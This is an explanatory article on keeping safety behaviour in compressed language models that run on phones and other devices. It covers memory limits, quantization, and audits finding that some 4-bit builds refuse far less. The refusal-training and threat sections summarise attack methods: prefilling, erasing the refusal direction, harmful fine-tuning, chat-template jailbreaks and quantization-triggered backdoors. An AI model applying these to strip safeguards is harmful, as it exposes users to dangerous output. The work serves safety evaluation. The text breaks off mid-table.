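# AI safeguards on phones and other edge devices

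## What changes when a model runs on the device

An edge device is a phone, laptop, vehicle computer, gateway or similar machine that runs an AI model itself instead of sending requests to a data centre. Language models began as data-centre services, and most people still use them that way. A model that runs on the phone keeps private messages there, works without a connection and avoids the delay of contacting a server. But its developer no longer controls it, and developers designed many of the usual protections against harmful use for models they control.

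Phones can hold only small models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola at roughly 4 billion parameters, or weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The model on the phone is also usually compressed. Developers test an original model, which typically stores each weight in 16 bits, and then they or someone else makes a 4-bit copy to ship. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party often makes this copy with a single command. Most published evidence on safeguards in this setting comes from chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and may not apply to larger ones.

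### Which safeguards can travel

A company that serves a chat model from a data centre can use six safeguards, two of which shape the model itself. Developers can filter the training data, for example by removing papers on making pathogens more dangerous, so that the model learns less of that material. After the main training run, they can add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Both safeguards are built into the weights, so they carry over to any device that runs the model, without using extra memory or slowing replies.

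Filters on inputs and outputs come third. Many of these are guard models, separate classifiers that label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. A developer can ship a guard model to a phone like any other software, but there it competes for memory and battery with the model it checks.

The other three safeguards depend on a server. Logs let a provider notice that one person has tried two hundred wordings of the same forbidden question, or that a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusal training) is spreading. An account ban stops that person from trying again. When staff find a flaw, they can change the model in the data centre, and every user gets the fix with their next message. A phone running the model offline sends no logs, needs no account, and keeps the same weights until someone installs new ones.

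Developers can recover some of the monitoring and control they lose when a model runs on the device. An app can report suspicious use to a server, but this gives up part of the privacy that was a reason for running the model locally. The app can also download a new model, but each user then has to download a gigabyte or more. *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a post by an engineer who works on phone models, warns that adoption plummets when the weights are too large to download comfortably. A new blocklist or adapter (a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its main weights) is a smaller download, but a phone that stays offline won't receive it. A weakness that a cloud provider would spot in its logs and fix within days can remain on phones for as long as people keep the old version.

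### The memory a phone can spare

Memory mostly determines whether a guard model can also run on the device. A model with 3 billion weights takes 6 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 3 GB at 8 bits and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Real files are slightly larger because compressed formats store some extra numbers for each small group of weights. *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes common formats in which nominal 8-bit and 4-bit weights actually take 8.5 and 4.5 bits, which brings the same model to 3.2 GB and 1.7 GB.

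The model needs working space too. Most of it goes to the key-value cache, the stored record of the conversation so far that a model reads when it writes each new token (a word or piece of a word). Shu, Sanim and colleagues (2026), in *TierKV*, give its size as

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2 bytes

The first 2 counts a "key" and a "value" for each token, and the last is the size of a 16-bit number. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. That comes to about 115 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens needs 0.47 GB, and one of 32,768 tokens needs 3.8 GB, more than twice as much as the 4-bit weights. (Shu and colleagues give about 1.8 GB for the longer conversation, which is what their formula yields with one byte per number instead of two.)

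iOS lets an app use much less memory than the phone has. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that iOS terminates an app when its memory use nears 6 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro with 12 GB. A developer's post on Apple's forum, *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, reports the same limit on phones with 8 GB and with 12 GB. In that developer's case, Google's Gemma 4 took 4.4 GB once loaded and left about 1.7 GB for everything else.

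Both measurements used a special permission for a higher memory limit. Apple offers this permission only on some devices and tells developers to make sure their apps still work without the extra memory. Another forum post, *iPadOS 26.4+ significantly reduced per-app memory limit from 6GB to 3GB*, describes a system update that halved the limit on an 8 GB iPad.

Android sets its limits differently, but the result is similar. On a OnePlus 12 with 12 GB of memory, Shu and colleagues count about 6.8 GB for all apps combined after the system's share. *Mobile AI is different* advises that an app on an 8 GB phone can rely on only about 2 GB. This is a cautious planning figure that apps can exceed. *Menta* (2025), a mental-health project, ran 4-bit models of 2.3 to 2.4 GB on an 8 GB iPhone 15 Pro Max.

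The table subtracts the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model and a 4,096-token cache from three allowances taken from these reports.

| Nominal bits per weight | Weights | Left of 6 GB | Left of 3 GB | Left of 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 GB | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 8 | 3.2 GB | 2.3 GB | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | 1.7 GB | 3.8 GB | 0.8 GB | nothing |

The remainder has to hold the rest of the app, the temporary buffers of the software that runs the model, and any guard model. At 4.5 bits per weight, a guard model with 1 billion parameters takes 0.56 GB and one with 8 billion takes 4.5 GB. The smaller guard model fits easily beside a 4-bit model under the 6 GB ceiling and barely under the 3 GB ceiling, while the larger one doesn't fit beside it under either.

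When memory runs short, Android first pushes idle data out of memory and then kills background apps. An app with a language model is more likely to be killed because it uses so much memory. In *mzCache* (2026), Yu, Kim and colleagues show that the wait for the first token grows from 0.8 to 16 seconds when a user returns to a model that the system has pushed out. Google avoids this for Gemini Nano by running it as a system service with its weights locked in memory, where they take up space even when nobody is using the model. Ordinary app developers can't do this, so every gigabyte a guard model uses makes Android more likely to kill the whole app.

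### Why reading the weights sets the pace

Memory also limits speed. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights. The memory of a Galaxy S25+ delivers at most 84.8 GB per second, according to Yu and colleagues. A 4-bit model with 3 billion parameters requires reading 1.7 GB per token, which takes 20 milliseconds at that rate, so it cannot write more than about 50 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. At 16 bits, the same model would be limited to 14 tokens a second.

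The arithmetic is light by comparison. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 6 billion operations in total. At a trillion operations a second, a modest rate for a phone's graphics unit, this takes 6 milliseconds.

Song and colleagues found that on a laptop, going from 2-bit to 16-bit weights, about eight times the data, cut the writing speed of two 3-billion-parameter models by 67% and 68%. The cut would have been 87.5% if speed depended only on reading weights, so other work, such as unpacking the compressed weights, evidently takes time too. Making the prompt eight times longer reduced writing speed by less than 5%.

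When a model reads a prompt, the processor handles many tokens together and loads each weight once for the whole batch, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Song and colleagues varied the number of processor cores on a server and found that extra cores sped up reading far more than writing. A guard model that reads a message and answers with a single word mostly does reading, which takes less time per token than writing.

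### How quantization works

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. Software usually applies the rounding to small groups of weights, often 32 or 64 at a time, and gives each group its own scale. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, write the rounding with a scale and a zero-point. For a weight w at 4 bits, with the scale set by the range of the group, it looks like this:

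s = (max − min) / 15

q = clip(round(w / s) + z, 0, 15)

stored value = s × (q − z)

Here s is the step between neighbouring values, and max and min are the largest and smallest weights in the group. The file stores q, a whole number from 0 to 15. The zero-point z is the value of q that represents zero, and "clip" moves any value outside the range to the nearest endpoint.

If a group's weights run from −0.6 to 0.6, the step is 1.2/15 = 0.08. A weight of 0.10 is 1.25 steps above zero, which rounds to 1. With z = 8, the file stores this weight as the code 9. When the model runs, the software turns that code back into 0.08 × (9 − 8) = 0.08, which is 0.02 below the original weight. No weight in this group changes by more than half a step, or 0.04.

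Grouping limits the effect of outliers. If a group ran from −6 to 6, its step would be 0.8 and the same weight of 0.10 would become zero. With small groups, one extreme weight reduces the precision of only a few dozen neighbours. Grouping requires extra storage because a 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit to each.

Small differences in the recipe give different errors. Song and colleagues describe a variant that counts steps upward from the smallest weight in the group. With the same step of 0.08, it turns 0.10 into 0.12. Their symmetric variant sets the step to the largest weight divided by 8, which is 0.075 here, and turns 0.10 into 0.075. Of the three 4-bit recipes, one makes this weight too high and two make it too low, and a model has billions of weights. A model can therefore have more than one 4-bit version, so the useful unit is the build, meaning one particular compressed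 copy made with one method, bit width and set of settings.

Most builds for phones and laptops use one of three formats or methods:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware, and it comes in many bit widths, among them the popular Q4_K_M at about 5 bits per weight.
- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the model's internal signals, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
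- GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come so as to cancel part of the error already made.

Four-bit builds are popular because they preserve ability fairly well. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-3B, a model from Alibaba, solved 80.9% of a set of school mathematics problems at 16 bits, 76.8% in a 4-bit build and 48.5% in a 2-bit build. People choose a build by checking its ability, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* that a method that preserves accuracy won't necessarily preserve safety, and could improve or worsen it. Kadadekar (2026) found in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that compression can change how often a model refuses.

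### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually has two parts, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals. In preference optimisation, further training makes the better-rated kind of reply more likely. This training appears to make the model refuse harmful requests in general, but Qi and colleagues found that its effect is narrower.

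Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B. The Chat version, which had been through refusal training, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had not, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started the base version's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so these few words had nearly the same effect as refusal training.

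Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse, forcing refusal-trained models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. The share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer. They plausibly attribute this to gaps in training. People do not naturally write training examples that start giving bomb-making instructions and then stop. And a model that consistently opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening during preference training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

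Refusal is thus largely decided in the first few tokens of a reply. The experiments date from 2024 and used 7-billion-parameter models, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way, based on the same work. If refusal depends on the first word or two, a slight change in the weights from compression might be enough to change whether the model refuses. This is only a suspicion until someone tests it on actual builds.

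A second finding concerns the inside of the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for requests that the model should refuse, average them again for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction r along which refused and answered requests differ. For an activation x, the operation

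x − (x · r) r

removes whatever part of x lies along r and leaves the rest alone.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the internal activations that controls refusal. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Editing the weights can make the erasure permanent, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

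In later work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing requests that were too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Erasing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, although the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that warranted refusal for other reasons. A single direction is therefore still a useful approximation for harmful requests.

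### Two threat situations

How much any of this protects depends on what the person holding the device can do to it.

An ordinary user with an unmodified device can type anything, paste in a jailbreak from the internet and keep trying in private, but cannot change the model, the app or the filter. Most people are in this group, including those the safeguards are meant to protect, such as a teenager who asks about self-harm. For these users, the refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines) and the error rate of a guard model are both useful measures.

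An owner who can alter the weights faces far weaker obstacles and can erase the refusal direction or retrain the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. If the guard model is a separate program on the same machine, the owner can switch it off. Kaya uses prefilling to measure how firmly a build refuses but does not consider it a realistic attack on local weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly.

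Refusal training and filters do little against such an owner. Developers can still reduce the risk by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or, if they can, removing it permanently. The device can also help by blocking the owner's access to the weights, but only if the weights are secret. Meta publishes the weights of Llama-3.2-3B, so an app that hides its copy doesn't stop anyone from getting them.

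People share altered models, so someone with no technical skill can download one and benefit from another person's tampering. A user can also end up with an altered model without knowing it. Li and colleagues point out that adapters are often distributed separately from the models they modify, so an outsider could tamper with one before the user installs it.

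## An audit of 51 compressed models, and the audits that disagree

If a refusal depends on the first few words of a reply, rounding a model's weights might be enough to undo it. In June 2026, Kadadekar, an independent researcher, published an audit that tested this on the kinds of compressed models people download and run. The audit also tested a common shortcut, in which people who release compressed models first check that the answers are still good and, if they are, cut back or skip the safety tests.

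Kadadekar tested six models from four families: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2. The GGUF builds covered seven levels of precision, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, which is nominally 2 bits. Another eleven builds used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ. Each pairing of a model with a format counts as one row, and the 51 rows consist of six baselines and 45 compressed builds. Each model's baseline was its 16-bit version where Kadadekar had one and otherwise the most precise build available. Two models seem to have had an 8-bit baseline, since the results list only four 8-bit builds.

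Each model answered 735 quality prompts, which asked for summaries, code, creative writing and so on. The answers received three automatic scores. BERTScore compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer, ROUGE-L compares the wording, and the third score measures coherence. Each model also answered 468 safety prompts, including plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench set, jailbreak prompts, questions that invite popular falsehoods, and multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype.

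Kadadekar measured refusal by matching replies against phrases typical of refusals and by asking a second language model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether each reply refuses. A build counts as "hidden-danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline while refusal falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this rule. A tenth met a looser version that allows quality to fall by up to 5 points.

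| Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
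| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (looser rule) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are in this table. Two more, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality and refusal together, so an ordinary quality check would catch them. By elimination, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B seem to be the only two that Kadadekar did not reject.

The smaller losses are less certain. Every change in refusal in the table is a whole multiple of 1/220, so each rate was probably measured on 220 prompts. Chance alone can move such a rate by several points. A measured fall of 12 points is probably real, but the true fall could easily be 6 or 18. Falls of 55 to 68 points are far too large to be due to chance.

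### Four bits in one format and four bits in another

The results look very different when sorted by format. The next table uses the refusal rates from the Gemma judge.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
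| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

The refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six Q4_K_M builds, but by more than 50 in the worst AWQ and GPTQ builds. People would call all of these 4-bit models. Q4_K_M keeps slightly more, about 5 bits per weight, but refusal rates fell far less even in the Q2_K builds than in the worst AWQ and GPTQ ones.

Still, Kadadekar rejected one Q4_K_M build and advises against treating the format as safe by default. The two ways of measuring refusal can also disagree, and on the Q4_K_M build of Mistral-7B they differed by 65 points. Phrase matching misses refusals in unusual words, and it can count a reply as a refusal when the reply opens with a disclaimer and then helps. The Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B is on the hidden-danger list for a loss of 13.6 points, but by the Gemma judge's labels no Q3_K_S build changed by more than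 8.2 points, so on that measure it would not have been listed.

As a further check, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies. Its labels matched the Gemma judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds stayed on the list under the new labels. Both judges are language models, though, so they could make the same mistakes.

### Why good answers do not imply refusals

A quality score could replace a safety test only if the two moved together in every model. Kadadekar computed the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for example, rose and fell with refusal in three models and moved in the opposite direction in the other three. Pooling all the builds into one correlation therefore gives a figure that is wrong for about half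 the models.

Quality prompts are harmless requests, which a model should answer, so a build could lose its entire ability to refuse and still score perfectly on them. A team that tests quality first, and tests safety only when quality looks doubtful, would approve the Llama-3.2-1B builds at the top of the table without sending them a harmful request. Kadadekar recommends running both kinds of test on every build.

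Internal measurements did not distinguish damaged builds from sound ones either. The refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even in builds that had largely stopped refusing. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true in sound and damaged builds.

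The visible change was in how refusals began. An uncompressed model tends to open its refusals with the same stock phrase. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of refusals that used the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This fits the earlier finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

Kadadekar combined four such features into a warning score, which flagged all ten dangerous builds and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. The weights and cut-offs come from the same 45 builds, so the score may do worse on new ones. Computing it also requires collecting the build's replies to harmful prompts, which is already most of a direct safety test.

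### An audit that found little damage

In the same month, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a much less alarming conclusion in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine chat models from six families at three precisions: the 16-bit original, an 8-bit GPTQ build and a 4-bit AWQ build. They ran each at six temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to their computed probabilities.

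This gave 161 configurations with roughly 2,000 replies each, about 322,000 in total. A panel of six language models judged them. The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. In seven of the nine models, attack success was no higher in the 4-bit build than in the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with. Its attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

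Prasad and Pal were more worried about temperature. In vulnerable models, raising it made the decision to refuse or comply unstable, even where average attack success hardly changed. Their measure of this instability reached 53% at a temperature of 1.0. This matters a good deal on a phone, where a user can send the same request ten times in private and needs only one reply to comply. An average over single replies therefore understates what the user can get.

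Compression and temperature did not consistently worsen each other's effects. Results ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 on an index that is positive when the combined damage exceeds the sum of the two separate effects.

The results of a larger 2025 audit, which covered 66 quantized variants of four models, fall somewhere between the two. It compared six quantization methods on four sets of safety tests, and people judged some of the answers. Quantization could weaken safety, but no method was consistently best across models, bit widths and tests. Some variants came from quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns to work with rounded weights. Several of these were still less safe than variants rounded only after training.

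### How far the designs explain the disagreement

The format can't explain why the audits disagree. Prasad and Pal used AWQ for their 4-bit builds, and AWQ was one of the two formats that did badly in Kadadekar's audit, where four of the five AWQ builds failed.

The choice of models explains more. The three largest losses in Kadadekar's audit came from two small models, Phi-2 and one with 1 billion parameters. Both audits also included a 4-bit model that got much worse, and the one in Prasad and Pal's audit had the weakest safeguards to begin with. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) supports this. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed with AWQ and GPTQ. On English jailbreak prompts, the share of safe replies never fell by more than 4.6 points, and in three of the six builds it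 rose slightly. It also reports that the 2025 audit found larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. Size isn't the only factor, since Mistral-7B lost 12 and 16 points in Kadadekar's tests.

The audits also differed in whether they measured refusal or attack success. A reply can fail to refuse and still be useless to an attacker. If a damaged 1-billion-parameter model rambles when asked for bomb-making instructions, its reply would count as a loss under Kadadekar's measure but should not count as a successful attack.

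An audit's result depends on how the model's replies are judged. Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights, and the compressed model produced only invalid or irrelevant text. The automatic classifiers for two of their English tests still scored every reply as a successful attack. The researchers rightly excluded this model from the rest of the analysis.

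Even when one team audits a single build, one test can show a large loss of safety while others show almost none. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B fell 41.8 points, from 76.5% to 34.7%, on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Its rate of harmful answers rose by only 0.6 points on one set of dangerous requests and 1.3 on another.

The software may also have affected the results. Kadadekar ran GGUF builds through Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and used AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ for the other formats. Programs can differ in how they apply the chat template, the fixed layout of markers separating the user's message from the model's reply. A model given the wrong layout can stop refusing harmful requests even if its weights haven't changed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which departing from the usual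 template worked as a jailbreak. Two 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B also scored 8 points higher than the original on quality. Rounding alone shouldn't improve a model that much, so something else may have changed along with the weights, but the published results don't establish what.

Finally, Kadadekar counted builds that crossed a danger threshold, while Prasad and Pal counted how many models got worse at all. SmolLM3-3B's 17.5-point rise in attack success is larger than the 10-point drop in refusal that Kadadekar used as a cut-off, so even the less alarming audit contains a build that a safety team should reject. The audits still differ on how common such builds are, and neither sample, one of nine models and the other of six, is good enough to settle that.

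Differences in models and measures probably explain much of the gap, but I would not expect them to explain a 60-point fall in a format that looks harmless elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to run the same builds in the same software and score them both ways. Kaya's controlled test addresses whether the rounding itself causes such shifts or whether any small disturbance of the weights would do the same.

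### Larger losses outside English

All of Kadadekar's prompts were in English. Al Hakim and colleagues also used Korean and Arabic versions of the jailbreak prompts, and the losses were larger in those languages. The table gives the share of safe replies from each original model and the change in its two 4-bit builds.

| Model and language | Original | Change with GPTQ (points) | Change with AWQ (points) |
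|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | −7.0 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | −8.4 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | −16.5 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | −6.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% | −9.1 | −3.8 |

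All twelve Korean and Arabic results got worse. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B gave about half as many safe replies in both languages as the uncompressed model, which already gave few. Two 8-bit methods that set the rounding scale for activations while the model runs did better, losing no more than 3.6 points.

Some of these losses may come more from nonsensical replies than from dangerous ones. Al Hakim and colleagues used a single language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to sort replies as safe, unsafe or invalid, so answering a Korean prompt with gibberish also lowers a compressed model's share of safe replies.

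Even before compression, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 83% of the English prompts but only 15% of the Korean ones. For a Korean speaker, choosing a different model would make far more difference than choosing a different compression format. Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a repair that keeps the weights that matter most for safety at full precision.

### Stereotypes that refusal tests miss

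Several teams have looked for harmful stereotypes in the output of compressed models, such as the claim that students don't pay their rent. A model can still tell a landlord this even if it declines every request for weapon instructions.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026) report the clearest results by precision in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 questions that do not contain enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers, and the right answer is that one cannot tell. They asked each model every question five times at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Then they took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotyped answer and counted how many drew a stereotyped answer after compression.

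At 8 bits, 0.1% to 0.9% of these questions did, depending on the model. At 4 bits the range was 2.2% to 5.6%, and at 3 bits it was 6.0% for Qwen, 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Phi. Across all questions, the average share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, while the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

This method will count a few questions as newly biased by luck, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.3 and a question that drew no stereotyped answers in five tries may still draw one when tried again. The 8-bit builds are nearly identical to the originals, and their results put a rough ceiling of under 1% on this effect. The changes at 3 bits were also decisive. Based on the averages that Rath and Maliakkal report, a newly biased question then drew the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten.

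Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, was a poor indicator of new bias. It rose by similar amounts in the 3-bit Mistral build (10.2%) and the 4-bit Phi build (10.5%), but 17.7% of previously unbiased answers became biased in the Mistral build, compared with only 3.4% in the Phi build.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Hua and colleagues compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 versions quantized to 4 or 8 bits, using 13 sets of bias tests. In one set, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the average score did not change significantly. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some social groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. Larger models were no more resistant to these changes than smaller ones.

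Their explanation is that rounding changes decisions that were already close. When the original model was very unsure of an answer, compression changed it 10% to 20% of the time in most tests, but it rarely changed confident answers. If refusals work the same way, that would help explain why compression does the most damage to models with weak safeguards, since more of their refusals are close decisions. However, Hua and colleagues tested bias, not refusals of dangerous requests.

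These tests mostly ask a model to choose among fixed options. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) asked for free text in eight languages. Its first version, from July 2026, reported that compressed builds of Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of harmful requests and avoided stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, yet put a stereotype into about one in four open-ended answers. The usual tests miss this problem, but the paper did not show that compression caused it. With an independent judge, the rate was nearly flat, at 23.8%, 26.7% and 26.6% in three builds from about 5 bits down to 1. The rate rose steadily, from 4.2% to 7.8%, only with a judge from the same model family as the tested model.

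A revised version on 1 December added a task in which the model has to continue an article that opens with a prejudiced statement, and recorded whether the model challenged, corrected or declined it. Builds compressed to no less than 4.0 bits per weight responded in one of these ways about as often as the originals. At 2.8 bits and below, the rate fell by 25 to 54 points in every build.

The builds varied in what they wrote instead. Two builds of Qwen3.6-27B often just repeated the prompt. A 2.2-bit build of Gemma-4-31B endorsed the stereotype in 45% of its answers, up from 28%. Bonsai-27B, which its makers trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work with 1-bit weights, went from 8% to 28%, though it still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. A second judge confirmed a large rise for Bonsai but found a rise of only 5 points for Gemma. Before Ferrara added a rule for repeated prompts, one judge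 had counted dozens of them as endorsements, even though the words came from the test itself.

Most phones run much smaller models than these, but very low precision might allow a model of this size to fit on a phone. At 1.13 bits per weight, Bonsai's 27 billion weights take about 3.8 GB. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so it is unknown where the damage begins. Rath and Maliakkal's results at 3 bits, on smaller models and a different test, suggest that it may begin in that gap.

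### Testing the build that ships

The practical proposal from this work is to test the compressed copy itself. Ferrara (2026) argues for this in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an essay for policymakers. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on developers' evaluations of their models, but a developer can evaluate a 16-bit model and ship a copy a quarter of the size. Ferrara wants every evaluation to specify the precision and configuration of the build it covers, and also calls for tests with open-ended questions in several languages.

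The essay came out in August and relies on the July results. Its claim that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased" does not hold for the builds at 4 bits and above that Ferrara tested later. It also warns that labels understate how far a build has been compressed, but Ferrara's own measurements show that they overstate it. A "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B had 5.2 bits per weight, and a "2-bit" one had 2.8. Neither mistake affects the main proposal. Because labels can be this inaccurate, an evaluation should give the measured bits per weight.

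The audits of refusal support the proposal more strongly than the bias results do. Kadadekar found 4-bit copies of the same model that differed by more than 50 points in refusal, and even in Prasad and Pal's audit one model in nine became much less safe. When such differences are possible, a user can infer little about a particular copy from the original's results. There is also a security reason for the proposal. Work that Kadadekar cites has shown that someone can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

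A developer that compresses its own model can add these tests to its release process without much computing time or money. Kadadekar's whole project used about 150 hours of graphics-processor time, much of it on a laptop, and $25 of paid access to the second judge. Copies that volunteers make and upload are harder to cover, because the original developer may not know they exist and the volunteers have no duty to test them.

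## A controlled test on three phone-sized models

An audit can show that a 4-bit copy refuses less often than its original, but not why. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight slightly, and perhaps any change of that size would affect refusal. If so, audit results would differ simply because the audits test different models. In November 2026, Kaya tested this idea by comparing ordinary 4-bit builds with copies whose weights were changed by the same amount in a different pattern.

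The study used the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, all small enough for a phone. Kaya made most of the builds with mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers. Its default 4-bit format rounds weights in groups of 64 and uses 4.5 bits per weight.

Kaya tested the models in two settings. In the free start, a model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote its own reply. In the forced start, it received a plainly harmful request with the first few words of a compliant reply prefilled, and could continue that reply or refuse. Every build of a given model got the same opening words.

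Kaya paired all comparisons by giving both builds the same prompts and comparing their replies prompt by prompt. Kaya used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to label whether each reply did at least part of what the prompt asked. Churn is the share of prompts on which the two builds get different labels. The shift is the change in the share of replies labeled as doing what the prompt asked, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

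### Why one changed label proves little

Before looking at 4-bit builds, Kaya measured how often labels change when they shouldn't. Running the same 16-bit model twice with greedy decoding (temperature 0) gave identical text. An 8-bit build has such small rounding errors that it predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original. Yet at most 35% of its forced-start replies matched the original's token for token, and fewer than 10% did in the two Qwen models. Many labels also changed.

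| Model, forced start | Churn at 8 bits | Shift at 8 bits (points) | Churn at 4 bits | Shift at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
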